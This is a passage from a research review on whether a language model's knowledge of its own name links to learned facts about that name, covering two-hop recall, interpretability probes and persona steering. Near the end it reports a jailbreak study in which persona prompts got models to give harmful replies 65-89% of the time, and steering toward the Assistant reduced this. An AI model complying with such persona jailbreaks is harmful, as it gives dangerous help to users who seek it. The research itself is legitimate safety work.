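The experiment with Nadia and Scala always put the new fact first. For X, the order depends on when the model learned about X's German. A model learns "I am X" in post-training. If it read about X's German in pretraining, the name is the newer fact and comes first, as in that experiment. If a developer adds the description by fine-tuning afterwards, the description is the newer fact and comes second.

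Shi has results for this reverse order. One can teach a model, for instance, that Japan has a new head of state, and then ask who is head of state in the country of some Japanese citizen. After ordinary fine-tuning, the three models answered 81% to 89% of such two-hop questions correctly. They may have answered many of them without using the bridge, simply by giving the new name too readily, since the correct answer is the name they were trained to give. The training also damaged other knowledge of the same kind. Of the questions about other subjects that the models had previously answered correctly, such as the heads of state of other countries, they now got only 26% to 42% right.

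AlphaEdit, a method that changes a stored fact more selectively, left 93% to 99% of those neighboring facts intact. With it, the models correctly answered only 6% to 12% of the two-hop questions in which the second fact alone was new. The method ties its change to a subject named in the prompt, but the new fact's subject in these questions was the bridge, which the prompt never named. The low score may therefore reflect a limitation of AlphaEdit more than one of the models, although the weather question doesn't name X either.

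Training experiments on artificial facts also suggest that models have more trouble using a learned fact as the second step of two-step recall than as the first. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that models could use a new fact in the first step but consistently failed to use it in the second, unless they had seen that fact in the second step during training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise concludes that learning single facts does not prepare a model to use them in the second step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found a broader limit, in which models could use a fact in either step only if it had appeared in that same step of some two-hop question during training.

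If this carries over to large models, well-known assistants have an advantage. Pretraining text probably includes many sentences that describe an assistant without naming it and then report a habit, such as "the chatbot from that company always apologizes". These sentences would give a model practice in using facts about the assistant in the second step of recall. A handful of new documents that always call X by its name would not provide that practice.

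### Choosing a fair comparison

It is also unclear whether "I am X" should count as a natural fact or a new one, and the suitable baseline depends on the answer. The model learns "I am X" after pretraining, like the facts about Russ and Hay, but post-training may reinforce it far more thoroughly.

| How the model learned about X's German | Closest test with ordinary facts | Accuracy without written steps |
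|---|---|---|
| From pretraining text, before it learned its name | New first fact, natural second fact | About 20% on Llama 3 8B (Balesni and colleagues) |
| From later documents, if the name is just another new fact | Two new facts in separate documents | Chance (Balesni and colleagues) |
| From later documents, if the name is as firmly established as a natural fact | Natural first fact, new second fact | 6% to 12% with AlphaEdit, 81% to 89% with ordinary fine-tuning (Shi) |

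In the first case, a model that replied in German one time in five would have done no better than Llama 3 8B's average across the 17 sets of facts about people like Nadia. Comparing it with the failures on Russ and Hay would make identity look special when it wasn't. In the other two cases, the possible baselines range from 0% to almost 90%, so we can't tell from the published figures how surprising a German reply would be.

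A score of 20% would be more impressive on the weather question than on questions about Scala, because the weather question gives fewer cues and requires an action. Guessing is also not a concern with the weather question, since a model hardly ever answers an English question about the weather in German by accident, whereas it can often guess which city a bridge is in.

The safest comparison keeps the model, the bridge and the description the same and changes only the first fact. A researcher could teach a model trained as X that X is Nadia's favorite assistant, and ask it to answer the weather question as Nadia's favorite assistant would. This is the alias test of Berglund and colleagues with a real assistant in place of Pangolin. The researcher would then ask the plain weather question. Only the prompt that mentions Nadia cues the model to recall a name, so the test favors the ordinary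 fact. If the plain question still produced German more often, and the same training on documents about a competitor did not have this effect, that would be strong evidence against the entity-fact account.

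## Why combining facts fails and what a better link would need

There are two main explanations for why a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. The network may work out the bridge too late to use it, or in time but in a form that the second lookup can't use. A name that is active whenever the model replies would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

### A bridge that arrives too late

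A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, each passing its activations to the next. Suppose layer 20 supplies the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and layer 10 supplies the fact of who his wife was. When layer 20 produces Lennon's name, layer 10 has already run and can't use it to retrieve his wife's name. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes out Lennon's name and then processes it from the first layer.

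This explanation comes from *Hopping Too Late*, in which Biran and colleagues studied six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They copied activations from a two-hop question into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever they represent. If the model began to talk about John Lennon, the activation had presumably represented him. Using activations from the end of "Imagine", or its equivalent in other questions, they found the bridge, such as Lennon, for 41% to 78% of questions. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared at around layer 8 on average and the final answer at around layer 17.

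If models fail because the bridge appears too late, it should appear later on questions they get wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 12 on average for wrong answers and layer 9 for correct ones. Three of the other five models showed a smaller delay, and in the remaining two the bridge appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

Biran and colleagues have better evidence from a method they call back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the activation at an earlier layer, so the network could use the layers in between a second time. This could correct 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong despite knowing both facts, depending on the model and the word position. That is a lenient way of counting, because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair produced the right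 answer.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that models recall facts one step at a time. On questions that combine four facts, they found that Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at around layer 4, while the first bridge became readable only at around layer 6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. But they found no such reversal on questions that combine only two facts, so their objection doesn't apply directly to the German example.

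### Attempts to fix the order

Lateness can't fully explain why models fail to combine newly learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* points out that if a network stored facts in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck. Accuracy should then be around 50%, yet the models tested on Russ and Hay scored no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to put the facts in the right order across the model's layers. They trained first facts, such as Russ's marriage to Hay, into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B while keeping the other layers fixed, then trained second facts, such as Hay's birthplace, into layers 12 to 24. Next, they trained the whole network on combined questions and repeated the sequence. The loss on unseen combined questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

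Their other attempt was to train the network to compute the bridge. They added a term to the training objective that acted on layer 10, at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge. One version of the term pushed the activation toward predicting the bridge's name, and the other pushed it toward the name's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the name at the input to the first layer. Neither version improved the model's answers to unseen questions.

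This failure is weaker evidence than it seems about why models can't combine facts. The network learned to produce the bridge on training questions but hardly did so on new ones. In the embedding version, the cosine similarity between the activation and the right embedding was only about 0.2 on new questions (1 would mean they point the same way). The experiment therefore never tested a network that had the right bridge at layer 10 on an unseen question. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra term encouraged the network only to compute the bridge, not to use it in a second lookup.

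### The same name in two forms

Balesni and colleagues favor the other explanation, that the activation that leads a network to write "Hay" differs from the one it produces when it reads "Hay."

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of this because it removes the timing problem. It trains a small looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers twice. Any fact available on the first pass is available again on the second, so the model can't find the bridge too late to use it. The training data contained 10,000 invented facts about two separate groups of 500 items, but combined questions about only one group.

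After the first pass, the network gave the correct bridge a probability of nearly 1 for both groups. But it answered 8.3% of combined questions about the group it had seen only in single facts, compared with 71.1% of new questions about the other group. For the single-fact group, the activation that carried the bridge had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with the bridge's embedding.

Fu and colleagues then moved this activation h toward the embedding e of whichever item the network considered most likely:

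h ← (1 − α)h + αe.

They did this between the two passes, without further training. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the harder group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α at about 0.5 it came close to 100%. The network had already computed the right bridge and stored the second fact, so nearly all of the failure came from the form of the bridge. A probe would have detected the bridge in the failed cases too.

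*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* explains how such a mismatch can develop in an ordinary eight-layer network. The training data included 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which never appeared in a combined example. The network could use these held-out facts in the first step of a new question but not in the second.

Combining facts seems to fail because the lower and upper layers do different jobs. When the network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to turn that answer into output. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final activation from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly. For a combined question, the upper layers also have to take the bridge and look up another fact about it, which they were never trained to do with the held-out facts.

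Two remedies worked. One trained the upper layers on the held-out facts, presented as activations instead of words. The other made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, which raised accuracy from near chance to 84% when both facts were held out. Sharing weights also made the bridge's activation at layer 5 more like the one that reading its name produces at layer 1, with similarity rising from about 0 to 0.81. So the two explanations overlap in ordinary networks, where the upper layers may both lack the second fact in a usable form and receive the bridge in an unfamiliar one.

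### Training a bridge to map to itself

Lin and colleagues propose a simple remedy they call an identity bridge. For each bridge b, they add a training item whose input and correct output are both b. "Identity" here refers to the mathematical function that returns its input, not to a model's self.

Lin and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented single facts, which lead either from a starting item a and a relation r1 to b, or from b and a relation r2 to an answer c. To test whether a model could link the two facts, they took the activation it computed from a and r1 and inserted it in place of b in the second fact. If the model treated this activation as equivalent to b, it should have answered c. Models trained without the b → b items failed completely, while those trained with them could often find c.

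Lin and colleagues explain this with an even simpler model, which has one layer and gives every input token equal weight. Each token has a row of scores in a table W, with one score for each possible output y. The model adds the rows together and picks the output with the highest total:

score(y) = W[a, y] + W[r1, y] + W[r2, y].

The relations mostly determine whether the output is a bridge or a final answer. The specific answer depends on the row for a in W. Training on the first fact raises W[a, b], but no training item directly raises W[a, c].

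The b → b items indirectly raise a's score for c. They give b's row a high score for b, and the second fact gives the same row a high score for c. Ordinary training tends to find a table of low rank, in which a few shared patterns account for most of the rows. The row for a also needs a high score for b. Reusing the pattern in b's row provides that score without adding a new pattern, and it also gives a's row a high score for c. Without the b → b items, a's row has a high score only for b and b's row only for c, so they have no pattern to share. Lin and colleagues prove, for one relation per step and under some technical assumptions, that the simple model succeeds with these items and fails without them.

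The resulting model associates a directly with c instead of taking two steps. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut, and they found signs of it in pretrained models after fine-tuning on single facts. When a model started to answer a combined question correctly, it often also favored that answer when the prompt left out the first relation, for instance by asking in which city a novel, rather than its author, was born. For X, such a shortcut would be the merged fact "I answer in German".

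### How far the remedy extends

The identity bridge works less well as the facts become more complicated. When each starting item had one first relation, the small models answered nearly all combined questions correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations to nine, each leading to a different bridge, and this also happened in models built like LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. Starting training from smaller weights or penalizing large weights more heavily recovered much of the lost accuracy. Each bridge also needed its own b → b training item. When the researchers removed or scrambled some of these items, accuracy closely followed the proportion left intact.

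In a harder setting with 200 items and 20 relations, Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found that the identity bridge produced no composition. They achieved composition by also showing the model every fact in the position it would occupy as the second step of a question, with a placeholder in front of it. The model could then use facts in combined questions even if they had never appeared in a combined example. This worked only if the training data still included combined examples for the other facts and showed those facts in the new position too.

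Large pretrained models already have something like an identity bridge, since they can repeat a word on request. Lin and colleagues suggest that this partly supports composition, but it can't be enough on its own. Llama 3 8B can surely repeat the word "Hay", yet it couldn't say where Russ's spouse was born.

Even a good link may not last through training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a looped network that passes the bridge to its second pass as an embedding. When they trained it to predict only the final answers, it learned to answer almost all combined questions about unseen bridges and kept this ability. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% in the six runs. During the decline, the network still recalled both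 facts separately but became worse at using the bridge in the second step.

### Resemblance and the order of learning

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove a result that matches Lin and colleagues' for a small network with attention, which transformers use to combine information from different words. They treat two-step recall as analogy: if a network represents a and b similarly, whatever it learns about b carries over to a. In their model, training on b → b items makes the two representations almost parallel, and the network then answers every combined question. Without those items, the network still learns all the single facts, but the representations stay nearly perpendicular and accuracy on combined questions stays at chance. A GPT-2 model trained on the same kind of data scored 99.7% with the items and 0% without them.

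Xu and colleagues also show that the order of learning matters. In a related task, a network learns that two things share one property and that one of them has a second property, and it must infer that the other has the second property too. GPT-2 did this perfectly when it learned the shared property first, but scored 0.7% when it learned the shared property last. Three pretrained models scored 72% to 86% in the first order and 33% to 53% in the reverse. In the mathematical proof of this effect, the layers that represent the two things stay fixed during the second stage, which makes it easier to see why learning the shared property last fails. The GPT-2 experiment had no such restriction.

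### What this implies for a model's own name

None of these experiments involved a model's own name, so applying them to X is an inference. It suggests that a better link would have to meet two requirements:

1. The network must represent X before it reaches the layers that supply facts about X.
2. This representation must resemble the one that the network forms when it reads the name X in a document.

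An always-active persona would remove the timing problem, because the network would not have to look up its name after reading the question about the weather. But the persona would also have to form in a low enough layer, because at each layer a transformer can use information about earlier words only if it had computed that information by the layer below. If the representation of X formed only in the upper layers, a lower layer that held the fact about German could not use it, even though it was present throughout the conversation. Post-training could prevent this, since the same marker opens every reply and the network could learn to compute X from it within the first few layers. However, Danilov and colleagues found that the feature for being Gemma appears late, which suggests that post-training may not have this effect.

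The persona would not necessarily solve the format problem. The network learned that X answers in German by reading sentences about X, so the lookup depends on the internal state that reading the name produces. The state active when the model replies comes from the chat format, and post-training has shaped it to produce good answers. If the two states don't resemble each other, the model could have the same problem as the looped network of Fu and colleagues, in which the right bridge was available early and clearly readable but of little use for finding the next fact.

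Some kinds of post-training seem more likely than others to link the two. When a user greets the model as X, or a system prompt says "You are X", the model reads its name while speaking as the assistant. Mixing such conversations with questions about the model's name comes closer to training on b → b items than the questions alone, though the conversations are not exactly that.

The order of learning might matter too. If a model reads about X in pretraining and only later learns that it is X, it acquires the description before the resemblance, the unfavorable order in Xu and colleagues' work. Documents that a developer adds after post-training would come in the favorable order. The unfavorable order probably makes combining facts harder rather than impossible, since Llama 3 8B knew who created Scala long before it learned about Nadia and could still combine some facts of this kind.

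Researchers could test the format requirement by adapting Lin and colleagues' patching test. They would train a model called X on documents saying that X answers in German and that a competitor, Y, answers in French. Then they would take the activation from the start of the model's reply to the weather question and insert it in place of the name in an unfinished sentence such as "X answers in". If the model continued with "German", the activation would be functioning as the model's name does, because a general representation of an AI assistant would not make German more likely than French.

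## What a model's internal activity shows about its identity

That patching test can succeed only if the activation at the start of the reply already represents X. Studies of several models have found signs of an assistant at or near that point, but hardly any looked for the assistant's name.

### Activity in the chat format

In an early example from Anthropic, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found several features that were active across many different prompts in the chat format. The most reliable one seemed to represent dialogue and assistants in general, since in ordinary text it responded to scripts with speakers such as a host or a secretary. When asked who it was, the model normally answered that it was an AI created by Anthropic, but when the researchers held this feature at minus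 two times its maximum, it answered that it was a person who was there to help.

Suppressing a general assistant feature also removed the developer's name from the answer, so the feature and the name may be linked. But this was a single reply to a question about identity, which can prompt a model to retrieve its developer's name even without such a link.

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that respond to questions about the model itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and discarded any that were also active for "What is the weather today?" The remaining features concerned robots, ghosts, entrapment, AI that threatens humanity, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. Joshua Batson of Anthropic similarly told Scientific American that the model associates its assistant character with robots, science fiction films and news about ChatGPT. Both findings fit the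 generic-AI account.

However, if a feature for the name Claude were active in every reply, as the persona account predicts, the weather question would have activated it too, and the researchers would have discarded it. The search by Danilov and colleagues would also have missed such a feature. Templeton and colleagues list the features behind Claude's self-identity as a topic for future work.

Later work suggests looking at the chat markers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features and shows which features only one of them uses. Of the features that only the chat model used, 40% were active mainly on the markers that divide the conversation into turns.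 The network would also have to represent X at the marker that opens the reply for the name to affect the first word.

One of these chat-only features responds to personal questions, especially those about Gemma itself. Its activation reached 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?" Because the question triggers it, the feature behaves more like a stored fact the model looks up than like an identity that is always active.

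Some representations of the speaker apply to whoever is speaking, not just the assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one representation for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, and uses the same two whether the user or the Assistant is speaking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "I" in phrases such as "I need to" and "I should", no matter who is stating the plan. If "I" means only "whoever is speaking now", it can't lead the model to facts about X.

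### Telling the assistant's messages from the user's

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested more directly whether a network marks the assistant's turns as its own. They placed the same neutral text in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, so that only the formatting around it differed. They then measured the distances D between the three resulting activations and calculated

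R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2),

where A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system. A low value means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version stands apart. Li and colleagues counted a layer as marking the assistant's text if R_A was lower than the matching ratios for the other two roles in at least 80% of 75 test texts. They call this mark the self-index and credited a model with one if any layer beyond the first third of the network met the standard.

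Of 25 open models, 13 had a self-index. When Li and colleagues asked each model who had written the message, seven of those 13 recognized the assistant's messages as their own, and none of the other 12 did. Those 12 still reply as assistants, so a model can apparently do this without marking its turns in a way the self-index detects.

The researchers then edited the mark in six of the models that recognized their own messages, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions differed most, and replaced the assistant message's values along those directions with the user version's. The models then answered "you" (meaning the AI) at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made them attribute the user's messages to the AI, though this effect varied widely in size. Neither edit stopped them from reporting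 the last number in the message or multiplying two numbers.

One test comes close to two-step recall with the model itself as the bridge. A system prompt describes a guessing game in which one player sets a secret number and the other guesses it. A message then states that its writer is the setter. If the message is in the assistant's turn, the model should act as the setter and reply "Go ahead". Otherwise, it should guess. Nobody asks who wrote the message, so the model has to combine "the writer is the setter" with "I am the writer". Four models could do this, and one, Qwen3.8-27B, did so even without written reasoning. Editing a model's self-index shifted the role it took in the expected direction.

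So a network can link a description to itself without writing down the link, at least when both facts are in the prompt. For X, both facts come from training instead. The game also depends on a role rather than a name, so a model that had never learned its name could still play it.

The self-index may also depend on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out and ran the model without written reasoning, the number of layers that marked the message text fell from 64 to 9, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. A conversation that opens with the weather question has no earlier assistant message, so any signal of the network's role would have to come from the marker that opens the reply.

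### Recognizing its own writing

Post-trained models also process their own writing differently from other models' writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with the entropy of a model's predictions,

H = −Σ p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no such preference.

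A model can have its lowest entropy on its own text without knowledge of its name. When all five models had system prompts assigning them a pirate persona, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default Assistant, so that persona does have some special status. G. and Lindsey suggest that this is because the model assigns such text high probability and has had the most training on it.

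The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, so experiments on small models may miss it. It also changed during post-training. In Ai2's OLMo 3 32B, it first appeared only in the assistant's turn, after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample replies. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two replies, it also appeared in user turns and in text without chat formatting.

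The same paper has evidence about timing that is relevant to the German example. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over repeated attempts, the post-trained model chose the same topic far more often than the base model did. They also asked it whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. If they replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those from a request about haggis, the model could wrongly report that someone else had written its own free choice of food.

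The model seems to compare its answer with an intention it stored while processing the user's message. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that some Claude models also use earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from planted text. So a post-trained model can choose the topic of its reply before writing anything, and it would have to choose the language just as early to begin in German.

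### The Assistant as a point of comparison

A model can also identify text it wrote. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the model's activations that they could use to make the model claim or deny authorship of any text. This shows that the direction controls claims of authorship, but not whether the direction represents the Assistant.

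G. took up that question in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, using the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B. System prompts turned the model into 22 different characters, including a librarian, a professor, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. Each character wrote a one-sentence summary of the same 30 news articles. The model then judged the summaries as each of the 22 characters and as the unmodified Assistant, making 23 evaluators. For every pair of a generator g and an evaluator e, G. recorded

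Ev(g; e) = the probability that the model, as e, answers "Me" about text it wrote as g.

In each case, the character that had written a set of summaries was the most likely to claim them, with an average probability of 0.78. Mistaken claims were often one-sided. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

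The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. To see whether this reflected how the network represents the characters, G. averaged the activations at layer 5 of 80 under each system prompt and measured each character's distance from the Assistant. The further a character was from the Assistant, the less often the Assistant claimed its text (correlation of −0.88).

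The correlation was nearly as strong at other layers as at layer 5, with an absolute value between 0.74 and 0.88 from the first layer to the last. An identity signal at layer 5 would favor the persona account, because it would leave the network many later layers in which to look up facts about X. But the first layer has done very little processing, so part of the distance may reflect the different words in the system prompts. These distances also come from characters that the prompt names, whereas X's name is absent from the prompt.

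The paper's title refers to what happened when the model judged texts as other characters. One would expect the pirate to claim a text if the pirate's predictions for it were about as certain as those of the character who wrote it. For characters unlike the Assistant, this comparison predicted nothing. A better predictor was

ΔH_A(g; e) = H_Asst(text_g) − H_e(text_g),

which shows how much more certain the model's predictions are when it reads the text as e than when it reads it as the Assistant. The pirate tended to claim a text if it was easier to predict as a pirate than as the Assistant, whoever had written it.

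G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 other characters. For seven of the eight evaluators least like the Assistant, the Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 possible references, and no other character did as well overall. For evaluators that resembled the Assistant, such as the librarian, the Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd.

G. suggests that the network in effect estimates whether the current character or the Assistant is more likely to be the author. A system prompt moves the activations away from the Assistant's usual state, but the network may be able to reverse that shift and so draw on the Assistant persona even while playing a pirate. The Assistant persona would then always be available, as the first half of the persona account requires.

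The evidence for this is mostly correlational and comes from one model. G. calculated the Assistant's entropy in separate runs, so the results don't show that the network computes that entropy, or anything like it, while playing the pirate. In G.'s one causal test, steering along a direction for entropy lowered the probability of "Me" from 0.99 to 0.05. This confirms that uncertainty affects the judgment, but not that the Assistant's uncertainty specifically does.

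None of these tests involved the name Llama. G. also found signs that the network recognizes its own writing by a process similar to the one it uses for famous authors. For instance, the answer appears at similar layers and token positions. If the processes are similar, the network may recognize the Assistant's style much as it recognizes Shakespeare's, which would fit the entity-fact account.

### What pretraining contributes

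Some parts of the Assistant's character form during pretraining, before the model is trained to be the Assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so the researchers described a character named Alex who had the trait and let the model continue the text. To get a persona vector, they took the average activation for this Alex and subtracted the average for an Alex with the opposite trait.

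Usable trait vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherently. The evil trait reached full strength at around 12 billion tokens, while humor was still weak at the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still strengthened the same traits in the post-trained model.

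Post-training mostly changed how strongly the vectors affected behavior. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vectors, while DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. The main results also held for a second model, Apertus-8B, although most of its earlier vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training.

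A vector that the researchers extracted from text about Alex could therefore make the assistant rude. This suggests that the network represents a trait similarly whether it is reading about someone else or replying as the Assistant, which is some evidence that the format requirement can be met. But the researchers added the vector themselves, whereas in the German example the network would have to activate the description of X on its own, and it can do that only if it connects the Assistant with X.

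Pretraining gives a language model little practice at speaking as an AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined 42,500 continuations by Pythia-410M, a small base model, and found only 62 in which a speaker described itself as an AI. Base models referred to AIs in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied", in 29% of continuations. Post-training shifted the balance toward the first person by a factor of thirty. A model therefore first learns about AIs mostly in the third person, and post-training has to connect this knowledge to the model's use of "I".

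### The missing measurement

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) came closest to probing for a model's name, though their aim in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* was to find differences between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that their automatic labeling tool described as a general "OpenAI" feature. When they strengthened it, the model identified itself as ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI.

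If one feature both responds to text about OpenAI and leads the model to identify itself as ChatGPT, the network may represent OpenAI and its own identity in the same form, which would meet the format requirement. A more mundane explanation is that strengthening anything related to OpenAI makes the network produce a very common sentence. In either case, steering shows what happens when a researcher strengthens the feature, not whether it is active when a user asks about something unrelated, such as the weather. The Gemma feature that Danilov and colleagues found is the other close candidate, but it was often inactive when the model played other characters.

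Research on models that misstate their identity has mostly recorded what the models say. *who do llms self identify as*, a survey of 190 models, asked short questions such as "Who are you?" without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Some mistakes were very consistent. For example, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name, the name was almost always Claude. An earlier survey of 102 models, *some models don't identify with their official name*, quotes DeepSeek V3's written reasoning as "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly."

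Such answers can't show whether the name is active when nobody asks for it. To test this, researchers would need to probe for the name at the start of replies to unrelated questions, and to compare the model's activations on "I" with those on its own name. No published study appears to have done either, so the second half of the persona account, that the active persona carries the model's name, remains largely untested.

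One could compare a model's activations on "I" in the assistant's replies, on "Claude" and "ChatGPT" in ordinary articles, and, as a control, on "I" in the user's messages. In a model trained as Claude, the assistant's "I" should be closer to "Claude" than to "ChatGPT", and the user's "I" should not. The order should reverse in a model trained as ChatGPT, which would rule out one name being closer to "I" in every network. Testing Kimi K2.5 could also show whether the activations match the name the developer chose or the one the model tends to give. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes mistakes about a model's name from mistakes about its creator, so a probe should test for each separately.

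A model may rely on a name even if the feature for that name is only weakly active. Templeton and colleagues studied how Claude 3 Sonnet names the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The prompt doesn't mention California, and the California feature was only the 97th most active, but switching it off had one of the five largest effects on the answer. A feature for the name X could be just as weak at the start of the weather reply and still determine its language. To test this, researchers would have to switch the feature off and see whether the model still replies in German.

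## What changes when the assistant representation is strengthened or weakened

Researchers would have to find a feature for the name X before they could switch it off. Most have instead changed the representation of the Assistant as a whole, or of some other character, and observed how the model's replies changed. They do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction v to an activation h. Because the prompt stays the same, any change in the reply must come from the addition. A correlation found by probing could reflect something else, such as the wording of the question.

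Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it, since adding the direction doesn't show this. If the direction v has length 1, removing it from the activation h gives h' = h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about the Assistant. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which wrote out reasoning. With the help of Claude, they listed 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every character answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per character. Another model judged how fully each reply was in character. Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer activations over the replies that were in character.

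Next they looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. The leading direction had evaluators and consultants at one end, and ghosts and bards at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's ordinary replies lay 0.03 from the evaluators' end. On the next nine directions, these replies lay between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The characters a model can play therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble its default character.

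Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average and the other characters' average. It is close to this leading direction.

The characters fall in nearly the same order along the leading direction of each of the three models, with correlations above 0.92. Because the models have different names and developers, a direction they share is very unlikely to represent mainly a name.

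When the base version of Gemma processed the characters' replies, its leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the post-trained version's. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant made the models describe supportive or professional work, such as a therapist's or consultant's, more often and a religious purpose less often. If post-training adds the name to this direction, the addition is probably small, at least in Gemma. A small component could still matter, as the weak California feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

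### Taking on another identity

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the axis affects who the model says it is. They chose 50 characters close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer and a researcher, because models usually play these without giving up their own identity. When Qwen was instructed to be a debugger and the user asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model from Tongyi Lab. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

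Each character had four system prompts and five questions about identity, for a total of 1,000 combinations. All three models took on other identities more often when steered away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues plot the rates against steering strength but don't state percentages. Llama was the most likely to take on another identity, and its new identities were divided about evenly between human and nonhuman. Qwen was the most likely to claim to have lived a human life, while Gemma tended toward nonhuman identities. Under stronger steering, the models often drifted into mystical prose, as when Gemma, in the role of a judge, declared that it was the gavel.

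Weakening one general direction can remove the trained name from a model's answer. But the system prompt always offered another identity, and a model fully playing a human developer would not call itself Qwen. The name may have disappeared because the model adopted the other identity, not because the direction encodes the name. Asking "What is your name?" with no system prompt, at the same steering strengths, would help to separate these explanations.

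Steering along the axis also changes how often the model gives harmful replies. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, which told the model to be someone willing to cause harm. The jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received the questions alone. Steering toward the Assistant greatly reduced harmful replies. The model usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. For instance, when told to be an "eco-extremist" and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts rather than vandalism. Steering away from the Assistant made harmful replies slightly more common.

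The persona account predicts that strengthening or weakening one direction will change both what a model calls itself and how it behaves. A single stored fact about the model's name would not explain the change in behavior. The results therefore support the account's claim that an assistant persona is active while the model replies. They are much weaker evidence for its claim that this persona includes the model's name.

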